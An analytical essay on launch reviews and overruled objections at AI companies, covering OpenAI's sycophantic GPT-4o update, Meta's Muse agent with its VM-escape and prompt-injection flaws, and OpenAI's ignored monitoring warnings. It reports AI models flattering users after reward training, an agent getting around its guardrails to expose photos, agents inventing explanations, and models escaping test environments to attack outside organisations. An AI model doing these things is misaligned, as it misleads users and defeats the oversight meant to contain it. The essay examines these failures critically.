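| Offline evaluations | Scored answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Not stated | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in long conversations | Not formally | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Yes | No failure reported |
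| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Rarely; mostly used to track progress | Not reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, choices between two answers, and usage | Not stated | Users seemed to like it |

The tests that could block a release mostly covered users who wanted to do harm, such as someone asking for help with a crime. A sycophantic model can refuse all those requests and still harm a user who means well. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it doesn't say clearly whether a poor result on those tests would have stopped a release.

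OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but they hadn't yet turned that work into a launch test.

OpenAI runs its severe-risk tests and red teaming only on its most advanced models and on risky new kinds of product. It expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group would not have helped much either, because it deals with catastrophic risks.

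### How a thumbs-up changed the model

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

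A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

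- Honest reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The two replies score equally when *w*, the weight of user approval, is 0.4. If one change raises *w* from zero to 0.25, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.675 to 0.525. If a second change adds another 0.25, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. An engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong, so a review has to examine the combined model.

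Other evidence suggests that the thumbs signal was only part of the cause. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes an older method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the ones they preferred. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make it unsafe. If this account is right, the April update added a new measure of approval to a model that OpenAI had already trained heavily on approval, and some staff objected during training, well before the launch review, when a change would have been easier.

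The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted what appeared to be the original instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its postmortem, OpenAI discusses the system prompt only as part of the fix. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect a model less than training does, so its main explanation could still be right.

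### Why the A/B test could not settle the argument

OpenAI describes the decision to launch the update as a choice between good metrics and the subjective impressions of some expert testers. It launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later called that the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was giving the metrics more weight than the testers' impressions.

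There was a reasonable argument for launching. Testers who have spent months with one version may dislike any change in tone, and several were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. A company that stopped every update because someone felt uneasy would release very little, and might put its employees' taste ahead of its users'. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable their warnings were.

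Users' approval was itself part of the dispute. People tend to like both assistants that help them and assistants that flatter them, so a good A/B result fits either explanation. Suppose a manager thinks there is an even chance that the new version is sycophantic rather than better. Suppose also that users would prefer a better model in 80% of such tests and a sycophantic one in 90%. If users do prefer the new version, the manager should raise the chance of sycophancy to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These figures are also invented, but under any similar assumptions the good result gives no reason to dismiss the testers.

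A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers. OpenAI had also rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups during training, then counted thumbs-ups in the trial to see whether the training had worked.

Rare harm is also easy to miss in averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be seven people, and some of them might give the chatbot a thumbs-up if it agreed with their delusions.

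OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to check whether the testers' unease was justified. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Staff could have asked the old and new versions a few hundred factual questions, first neutrally and then with the user stating a wrong opinion, and counted how often each version changed its answer. They could have run a similar test with requests for feedback on bad plans. The results would have either given the product team evidence it could not easily dismiss or shown the testers that they were mistaken.

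### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It confirms the outline of the postmortem. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, did best in the A/B test, but the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then said it felt off.

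The Times gives more detail than OpenAI about what the company measured. OpenAI's postmortem mentions "usage patterns" without saying which ones, but four employees told the Times that users of HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Return visits had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. This makes the conflict of interest clearer, because a chatbot that encourages dependence would also do well on daily visits. OpenAI's spokesperson told the paper that return visits show the product is useful enough to come back to, and many good products do bring people back for that reason.

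The two accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. The difference matters because overruling a vague feeling is more forgivable than overruling people who had correctly identified the problem. The Times account is probably better evidence of what staff were discussing, although its sources spoke months later, when they knew how badly the launch had gone.

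The rollback solved less than OpenAI suggested. The postmortem describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Employees called that version, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Even after a public failure, the company accepted some sycophancy in return for a more capable product, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

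### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised six changes in the postmortem:

- It would let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before release.
- It would give more weight to spot checks by expert testers.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy.
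- It would measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. The company also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, which it had failed to do in April. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results call for some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to satisfy whatever produces the score, much as GPT-4o learned to please the users who rated its responses.

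In October OpenAI published an addendum on sensitive conversations, comparing the August version of ChatGPT's default model with one it had launched on 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the changes. OpenAI then confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that it had added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before release.

By July 2026, OpenAI could also estimate how often some problems would occur without exposing users to a new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how staff had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used automated graders to look for violations. They predicted that the share of replies breaking the mental health rules would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. This method would have been useful in April 2025 because it does not depend on whether users like the replies.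 But it replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it would probably miss a user who becomes more dependent over several weeks.

The same card includes a test that used long simulated conversations about mental health to provoke bad answers. GPT-5.4 followed OpenAI's rules in 98.5% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 82.0%, and the main GPT-5.6 model in 99.1%. OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it may not have had these results when it released GPT-5.5. But a reader can't tell whether a drop of this size would block a launch. The card has sections on mental health and hallucination but none on sycophancy, which OpenAI may now measure under another heading.

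Evidence that behaviour problems block launches is much harder to find. Apart from the cancelled adult mode, there is no well-documented case of OpenAI holding back a ChatGPT release because testers disliked how it behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before staff can use it widely. But OpenAI introduced them after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and they test for models exceeding their authority, not for flattery.

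Some evidence also points to pressure in the other direction. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By December, the Journal reports, Altman was asking for "better use of user signals". That month executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The Journal doesn't report that those employees were worried about safety, so the episode is weak evidence of a broken promise. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances such feedback with expert review.

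OpenAI retired GPT-4o itself on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, but many of them were deeply attached to it and some said it had saved their lives. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI retired the model partly because the company had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

### What a company can leave out

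OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that testers had noticed something wrong, or that it had no launch test for sycophancy, which its own rules discouraged. These embarrassing admissions are therefore strong evidence. Its description of the remedy deserves more caution, because the company benefits if readers believe it has fixed the problem.

OpenAI's account also gives no figures for the A/B test and doesn't say how many testers objected or how strongly. It uses "we" for the launch decision, so a reader can't tell whether a product manager, a safety executive or Altman approved it. The Times doesn't identify that person either. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what score the model had needed to reach, and noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

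OpenAI published its technical explanation only four days after the rollback began and called it an "early assessment". One way to check the explanation would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI may have done this privately, but the postmortem doesn't report such an experiment.

Companies also tend to write postmortems about failures the public has already noticed. HH was so absurd that users mocked it within hours, and OpenAI published two explanations in a week. GG was less obvious, stayed in use for months and never got its own postmortem. Anyone who studied only published postmortems would therefore miss the subtler failures, which may do more harm because they last longer.

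Outsiders may eventually see some of the missing records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a group of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a document subpoena in June 2026 covering sycophancy and user retention. Internal messages from the week of the launch could show whether the Model Behavior team put its objection in writing and who read it.

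## Leaked records of launches that went ahead

Employees sometimes show reporters the kind of internal messages that the attorneys general have demanded from OpenAI. Companies rarely publish these messages, which can reveal what staff knew before a launch and how executives answered them. But people often leak because they lost an argument, and reporters see only the documents their sources choose to show them.

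Several recent leaks concern Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta released on 8 September 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Meta's engineers had begun urgent work on flaws that could have let an ordinary user break into the company's systems.

### What Muse can reach

Muse can send emails, book travel, shop and make payments, and it keeps working when the user is away. Users choose which services to connect, such as email, calendar or health apps, and can disconnect them at any time. Katie Paul of Reuters reports that a second agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission first.

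According to the Associated Press's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), each agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer, which also holds its user's data. One physical computer, the host, can run many virtual machines, and a part of the Linux operating system called KVM keeps them apart. If a hostile email hijacks one user's agent, the damage should be limited to that user's virtual machine.

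In a virtual-machine escape, someone uses a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to gain access to the host. From there they may be able to reach other users' machines or Meta's internal services. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta offers outside researchers $300,000 for finding an escape, the highest reward on its list.

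Meta first released Muse only in the United States. Staging a release by country limits how many people a faulty product can hurt, but it does little against an escape, because an attacker needs only one account.

### From a delay in April to release in September

Meta had already postponed Muse once over security, so someone there had the power to delay it. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company had delayed the release in April to make the product more secure, and that the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar".

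The problem got worse over the summer. At least one flaw in Muse was related to an exploit found in Linux's virtual-machine code in July. Meta then received what its executives called "a sudden spike" in reports of escapes, and on 27 August several teams began a push to harden the service. Koebler, who saw internal posts and security documents and spoke to an anonymous source at Meta, reports that at least one flaw could have exposed sensitive internal databases to an ordinary Muse user. Staff raised the matter with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends.

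Meta released Muse 12 days after the push began. Employees testing it that week disagreed about how well it worked. One wrote that Muse had been so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". Another reported that when someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

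On 18 September three senior infrastructure executives wrote in a post to their staff that the hardening push had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Only two weekends fell between 27 August and the launch, so some of the work probably continued after the public started using Muse, although the executives may have been speaking loosely.

The leaks show that a serious security problem reached the top of the company and that the release date did not move. The public record doesn't show what choice staff gave Zuckerberg, or whether anyone asked him to delay the launch again. He may have heard that the teams could finish in time and agreed with them.

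### Whether the protections were "half-baked"

Koebler's source felt that Meta had asked its security teams to fix the flaws as fast as possible without delaying the launch, and described the result as "half-baked protections being rushed out". The source added that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026) reports that Meta also said in the statement that it had strengthened Muse through extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and rewards for bug reports, and that the work was continuing. The statement is a general defence of the product and doesn't address the charge of haste.

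The executives' post is better evidence than either statement, because they signed it and were writing to engineers who would have noticed a false account. It confirms the spike in reported escapes, the start date and some of the measures. It also counts in Meta's favour, because the company knew about the flaws and had several teams working on them before release. Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a big launch.

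It is harder to say whether the fixes were good enough. "Half-baked" is one person's judgment, and that person's claim about what senior engineers think is secondhand. The executives say that engineers reduced the number of systems the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses the host computers could contact. Neither measure repairs a flaw in the virtual-machine software, but both limit what an attacker can do after escaping. Someone who wanted the flaws repaired could call this half-baked, while an infrastructure engineer could call it the right approach on the grounds that Linux will always have another undiscovered flaw.

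A red team could test the protections by starting on a host computer, as if it had already broken out of a virtual machine, and seeing what it could reach in a week. If it found no user data, the source's fears would look exaggerated. Meta's simulated attacks may have included a test like this, but the company hasn't said so.

The engineers also had less time than usual. Paul reports that major technical and security incidents at Meta had risen 40% from the year before, and that staff were spending 70% more time on them. That is about 21% more time per incident. Muse was central to Zuckerberg's plan to earn money from AI chips and other infrastructure, on which Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion that year. An engineer who wanted another month would have had to argue against that plan, probably without being able to say how likely a breach was.

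### Confirmed flaws and employees' suspicions

More problems emerged after the launch. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2026) summarises a late September story in The Information, a technology publication, about a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds emails and files. An outside researcher had reported the flaw to Meta for a reward. The Information had seen Meta's internal incident report, so there is little doubt that the flaw existed. In late November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that could let an attacker read a user's private chats through a single malicious web page.

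Employees' own reports are harder to judge. By November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Reuters had seen over two dozen internal posts about its mistakes. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes staff who received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. One man, who used Muse for weather and tide reports when fishing, was sent the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts belonged to somebody else.

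He may have been wrong, because a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts pushed Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be inventing things to say. Ma (2026) writes in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", meaning the model had made them up. But Constantin (2026) notes in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. Meta could probably find out by searching its logs for any account with those balances. Outsiders can't search those logs, which may be why a group of states led by Montana has opened an investigation, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

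If Meta's explanation is right, the cause was a product decision to have Muse start conversations, presumably so that people would use it more. Muse did so even when it had no true information to offer. That would be less serious than a leak between accounts, but users would still have no way to tell whether a bank balance in a message was made up or belonged to someone else.

The evidence about Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is much stronger. Muse reminded one employee to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she said she had never given it access to other apps. Reuters then reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read messages through its notification permission on an Android phone, and through screenshots and Apple's accessibility features on a Mac. Reuters could not reproduce the access on an iPhone.

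Muse could read Signal messages, but Meta and its employees disagree about whether users had consented. One employee found that the Android permission was on by default. Meta says that Android users must opt in and that Mac users must confirm their choice more than once. Both accounts could be true, because Meta also says that employees test different versions from the one the public uses.

A security reviewer might have approved this feature, because reading notifications requires neither a bug nor an attacker. A privacy reviewer who asked at the design stage what notifications contain would have seen the problem, because they include messages from apps the user never connected to Muse and from people who never agreed to let Muse read what they wrote.

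In September the columnist Jason Aten claimed that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission, which Meta denied. Reece, an independent developer, tried to do the same thing with his own code and described the results in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026). The Mac blocked his program from the message database because he had not granted it full disk access. When he tried to go through another program, the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Muse had also invented an explanation of how it got the messages, so its account was useless as evidence. Reece concluded that Meta was probably right, but that it was too late to work out exactly what had happened.

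| Reported problem | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from virtual machines, before launch | Executives' post and internal security documents | Confirmed flaws; no known attack on users |
| Outsider's access to a user's virtual machine | Meta's internal incident report | Confirmed flaw; no known attack on users |
| Malicious web page that exposes private chats | Outside researchers' findings | Well supported; no known attack on users |
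| Muse reading Signal messages | Reuters reproduced it on Android and Mac | Access confirmed, consent disputed |
| Exposure of personal iCloud photos | An employee's post | One report, with no public test |
| Other people's bank balances | Employees' posts | Suspicion; Meta blames hallucination |
| Muse reading a columnist's messages | His own account | Disputed; a developer's test favours Meta |

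None of this proves that Koebler's source was right about the launch. The source predicted a massive breach, and none has come to light. The later problems involved web pages, permissions and conversations that Muse started, so more time on the virtual machines would probably not have prevented most of them. A longer delay might still have given other reviewers time to find them.

### How a severity rating can decide a dispute

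Meta rates incidents on a five-level scale. According to Reuters, Meta initially gave the flaw reported by the outside researcher a rating of SEV-2, the third-highest level, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. The word "initially" suggests that the rating changed. A news aggregator wrote in a summary that Meta had lowered it to SEV-3, but Reuters doesn't mention this, so the downgrade is unconfirmed.

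There are good reasons to lower a rating, such as finding that an attack needs several unlikely steps or that engineers have already fixed the vulnerability. But a lower rating can also mean a later deadline, fewer people working on the problem and less pressure to tell users. Meta had already released Muse when it rated this flaw, so the rating could not have stopped the launch.

A one-point change in a risk rating can decide whether a feature launches. Suppose the company with the email assistant rates each flaw from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for harm, multiplies the two, and blocks the release if the score is 12 or more. The security reviewer gives a prompt-injection flaw 3 for likelihood and 4 for harm, so its score of 12 blocks the release. The product manager points out that the attack works only if the user asks for a summary while the hostile email is near the top of the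 inbox, and proposes 2 for likelihood. The score falls to 8, and the company releases the assistant.

In this example, the two sides only changed a 3 to a 2, possibly without data for either number. Nobody overruled the reviewer or signed a risk acceptance. The change looks like a technical correction in a meeting, but it has the same effect as deciding to release with a known flaw.

Likelihood is especially easy to dispute when the flaw is in a language model, because an attack that usually fails on a single try may well succeed if repeated. A product manager who imagines a casual attacker will choose a different score from a reviewer who imagines a patient one, and the scale doesn't specify which to assume.

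Some severity scales also measure the wrong thing for a launch decision. In March 2026 Meta rated another incident SEV-1, one level higher than the initial rating of the Muse flaw. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes how an internal AI agent gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours. The Muse flaw could have let a stranger read a user's email. Meta may have rated it lower because it was something an attacker might have used, while the March exposure had already happened.

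That makes sense for deciding which emergency to handle first, but it works badly in a launch review, because outsiders can't attack a product they don't have yet, so every flaw found before release is hypothetical. Meta's reward scheme suits a review better because it pays according to what an attacker could reach. It ranks an escape into Meta's production systems highest, even if nobody has ever used one.

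Reviewers can abuse ratings too. If only a SEV-2 or worse blocks a release, a reviewer who wants a less serious flaw fixed has a reason to call it a SEV-2. After a few exaggerated ratings, the product team will stop believing the accurate ones as well.

A company could make it harder for both sides to change ratings without good reason by agreeing on worked examples before anyone has a launch to defend, as Microsoft's teams do when they set their "bug bar" early in a project. It could also require anyone who changes a rating to write down which fact changed. Engineers could lower a rating because they had blocked an attack route, but few people would want to sign a record that gave the launch date as the reason.

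### OpenAI's emails about monitoring

Release dates can also affect work done long before a launch review. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened version of a New York Times story, describes a dispute about how OpenAI tested its models rather than about a product feature.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. California has since sued the company over the break-in.

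The emails are strong evidence because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen. People who recall a warning after a disaster tend to remember it as clearer than it was, but an email keeps its original wording. Times reporters saw the emails, but relied on the two employees for the claim that nothing changed afterwards.

The headline is a little unfair, since the executives replied to the warning and rejected it, which isn't quite the same as ignoring it. Their decision could also be defended on the grounds that a company discovers that a model is dangerous by testing it, so slow testing carries its own safety risk. More monitoring might also have seemed excessive before any of the company's models had carried out a large break-in. But the executives' stated reason was the release schedule. It is also unclear what monitoring the employees wanted, how long it would have taken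 to set up, or whether it would have caught the models in time.

The employees seem to have had no formal procedure for raising their concern. OpenAI's published rules at the time focused on what a model could do and whether to release it, rather than on how the company conducted its tests. The safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal use would give employees a place to raise a similar warning. Without such a step, a reviewer at the end of the process sees the test results but may never learn how carefully the company ran the tests.

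Independent researchers also told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security flaws. They said they could read employees' internal communications through some of the flaws, and that others would have exposed the company's code and users' chats.

### GitHub and Grok

In August 2025 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced that it was adding Grok Code Fast 1 to Copilot, its programming assistant. The model was made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models had already drawn criticism for offensive output.

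Techzine's *Criticism surrounding the integration of Grok into GitHub Copilot* reports that Eric Bailey, a senior designer at GitHub, posted on Mastodon that the company had pushed Grok through with a superficial security check and against the wishes of an engineering team. He said management was not listening to employees and urged users to complain on social media and to GitHub's support staff.

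GitHub said the model had gone through a full review, with automated evaluations and manual testing, and that it assesses every partner's model under Microsoft's standards for responsible AI. This doesn't quite answer Bailey, because a team can complete every check and still do it too fast. Tests for responsible AI may also focus on offensive or harmful answers, whereas a security reviewer would want to know whether the model writes vulnerable code and what happens to the customer's code.

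Bailey probably believed what he wrote, since he used his real name and criticised his employer while he still worked there. But he was a designer, and it isn't clear whether he saw the security review or heard about it from colleagues, so his account of it may be unreliable. He also objected that the decision conflicted with GitHub's values. David Celis, a former employee, called the addition of Grok unnecessary and offensive. A longer security review would not have resolved these objections, because no test can determine whether GitHub should do business with xAI.

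GitHub limited the release to a public preview. Business customers could use Grok only after an administrator switched it on, and individual subscribers had to select it from a menu. These limits let customers avoid the model, but didn't help the engineers who hadn't wanted to add it.

GitHub does not appear to have published the review or reopened the decision, and no public evidence has emerged of a security failure that a slower review would have caught. Nobody from the engineering team seems to have publicly confirmed or denied Bailey's account. The claim that the review was rushed remains unproven, with only one named accuser and a general denial.

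### What the objectors could do

| | Muse | OpenAI's model tests | Grok in Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | An anonymous source, who said many senior engineers were worried | Two employees | A designer, who said an engineering team also objected |
| Who decided | Not public; staff took the problem to Zuckerberg | Top executives | GitHub's management; no name is public |
| What the objectors or their colleagues did | Worked on the flaws before launch and escalated | Emailed executives | Appealed to users |
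| What changed | Limits on what agents and hosts could reach | Nothing, according to the employees | Nothing known |

Meta's engineers achieved the most, even though they didn't change the launch date. They ran the systems that Muse depended on, so they could make it safer without having to win an argument about when to release it. OpenAI's two employees needed someone else to fund the monitoring and accept a slower schedule, but the executives who could agree to that also wanted the models released on time.

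No record from the three companies shows that an objector could veto a launch. Microsoft's old security rules made the product team responsible for taking a disagreement to the executives. At OpenAI, the worried employees had to go to the executives themselves, and the schedule continued while they waited for an answer.

Bailey's appeal to users was the weakest of these options. GitHub had already announced the model, and a company that backs down after an announcement has to publicly admit a mistake. Going public can also make colleagues less willing to discuss the next problem in writing.

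### The disputes that never leak

Most disagreements over a launch probably end quietly. A reviewer finds a flaw, the product team complains but fixes it, and the feature comes out two weeks late. People don't take stories like that to reporters, and few reporters would cover them.

Counting news stories can badly overstate how often these disputes end in harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers object to 200 launches. In 150 cases, the team fixes the problem or the reviewer withdraws the objection. In the other 50, the company releases the feature anyway; 40 of those releases cause no harm and 10 hurt people. If reporters hear about 1 of the 150 resolved disputes, 2 of the 40 harmless releases and 6 of the 10 harmful ones, they will publish nine stories, and six of them (67%) will end in harm. But harm follows only 5% of all the disputes, and 20% of those in which the company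 overruled the reviewer.

Leaks can also understate how often companies overrule their reviewers, because employees risk their jobs by leaking and some harm goes unnoticed. A company that overrules its reviewers every week could look well run from outside if its staff are loyal or frightened enough. Leaks therefore can't support even a rough estimate of how often this happens. They are much more useful for establishing what people wrote on a particular date, as with the emails at OpenAI.

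Muse was nearly an example of a dispute that ended quietly. Meta held the product back in April because it wasn't secure enough, which is what a launch review is supposed to achieve. The delay became public in Paul's report because Shah, the executive defending the September launch, cited it as evidence that Meta had been careful.

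## How objections come to be called obstruction

In August 2026 an employee at Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, asked for a few days to test new code for security holes before it went live, a much shorter delay than Meta had allowed for Muse. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, replied in the company's security chat channel that the request was "bullshit and loser thinking".

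### A few days at Proton

*Manifestos, Fear, and 'Loser Thinking'* (Cox, 2026) reports an exchange between Yen and a Proton employee who wanted a penetration test, in which testers attack software to find a way in. Yen answered that Proton could be both fast and secure, and told staff to stop "lovingly handcrafting" code and use AI more. Cox saw internal messages and spoke to eight current employees and one former employee.

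The dispute was therefore about using AI to write code, not about releasing an AI feature to customers. Cox describes the code only as newly written, so AI may not have produced the code the employee wanted to test. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Proton CEO Told Staff to Use AI More* (2026), a summary of Cox's investigation, chief technology officer Bart Butler said in a meeting that AI had written 90% of Proton's code in October. In September he had posted a manifesto in which he looked forward to AI reviewing most of the code as well.

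Yen also set up an email address where employees could report anything blocking the use of AI, so that leaders could "ruthlessly smash everything that stands in the way of AI velocity". The address could bring in useful complaints, such as reports of missing software licences. But requests for more security testing also slow things down, and the published wording doesn't exempt them.

Employees told Cox that colleagues with real security concerns kept quiet because they feared Yen would berate them publicly or threaten their jobs. On 26 October the company announced that it would "re-interview" some staff about how they used AI. Bot Mutiny's *Proton Re-Interviews Staff About AI Use* (2026) quotes the email's warning that the resulting review could affect "continued employment". Constantin's *Proton CEO* (2026) adds that the interviewers would come from outside each employee's team, from a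 pool of leaders who had shown "strong AI capability". An engineer who had spent the autumn asking for slower releases had reason to worry about how the interviewers would judge those requests.

Proton's spokesperson did not dispute Cox's reporting. The spokesperson said that some people were unhappy with the company's direction or misunderstood it, and that Proton had sometimes been "too blunt" in its determination to move fast. On Reddit, Proton denied that it was using AI as an excuse for layoffs and said it wanted to find out who needed more support.

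Yen cancelled the re-interviews on 30 October, the day after the investigation came out. In *Proton's CEO Cancels AI 'Re-Interviews'*, Cox (2026) reports that Yen told staff he was responsible for "a communication failure" but was "still going to push". Butler said that using AI well did not mean giving up on security. One employee said the company would now measure the same things in performance reviews.

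The chat messages are strong evidence of how Yen answered the request. The accounts of fear are weaker evidence because they come from nine people who chose to speak to a reporter, though Proton had a chance to contradict them and didn't. It is not publicly known whether the employee got the few days, and no one has publicly traced a security hole in a Proton product to AI-written code.

### From the objection to the objector

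A technical objection can become a complaint about a person in five steps:

1. The company fixes a release date.
2. Release becomes the default, so the objector has to prove that it would do harm.
3. The objector can't prove it, because the evidence before a release is uncertain.
4. Colleagues explain the objection by the objector's attitude, such as timidity or a dislike of change.
5. Other people see this and keep their own doubts to themselves.

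Proton fits this pattern only in part, because no launch date appears in the published messages. Its executives worried about pace, and an internal document blamed "insufficient velocity" for putting the year's revenue target out of reach. A general demand for speed may be harder on a reviewer than a deadline, since it doesn't pass and every request for time conflicts with it. OpenAI's case was closer to the usual pattern. Its executives told two worried employees that tests had to move fast to keep releases on time.

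Yen didn't ask the employee to prove harm either. He said that speed and security were compatible, which may be true, but in the published messages he didn't suggest another way to check this code. Uncertainty about whether the code was secure fits this case better. Companies run penetration tests to find out whether there are security holes, so an employee who asks for a test usually can't point to one yet.

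The shift from discussing the objection to criticizing the objector's attitude is the easiest to see. Yen followed his first message with "only losers think like that", and Slashdot's *Proton CEO Is In 'Full AI Psychosis'* (2026) quotes him telling the security channel to "get onboard or get crushed". But this may have been his usual manner rather than the result of a gradual shift. In May, Proton had announced encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers and disclosed that it didn't yet protect older emails. Users complained, and when engineers explained to Yen why they couldn't fix this immediately, he called the whole thing stupid, even though they had only been accurate about a limitation and nobody was asking for a delay that time.

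Some employees did speak up. Another employee asked how Proton would keep AI-generated code free of security problems, and wrote that AI wouldn't "magically solve our problems" because security was a low priority. A senior employee suggested helping people who had fallen behind instead of re-interviewing them. Some staff who were afraid to object internally went to a reporter, and Proton's leaders then had to answer them in public.

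Reviewers can also lose an argument without anyone attacking their character. OpenAI overruled its testers on the GPT-4o update, but no known account describes an executive calling them obstructive. Most of the harm from an insult probably comes later, when somebody else notices a problem and has to decide whether to mention it.

### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

The best-studied example of a reversed burden of proof comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets.

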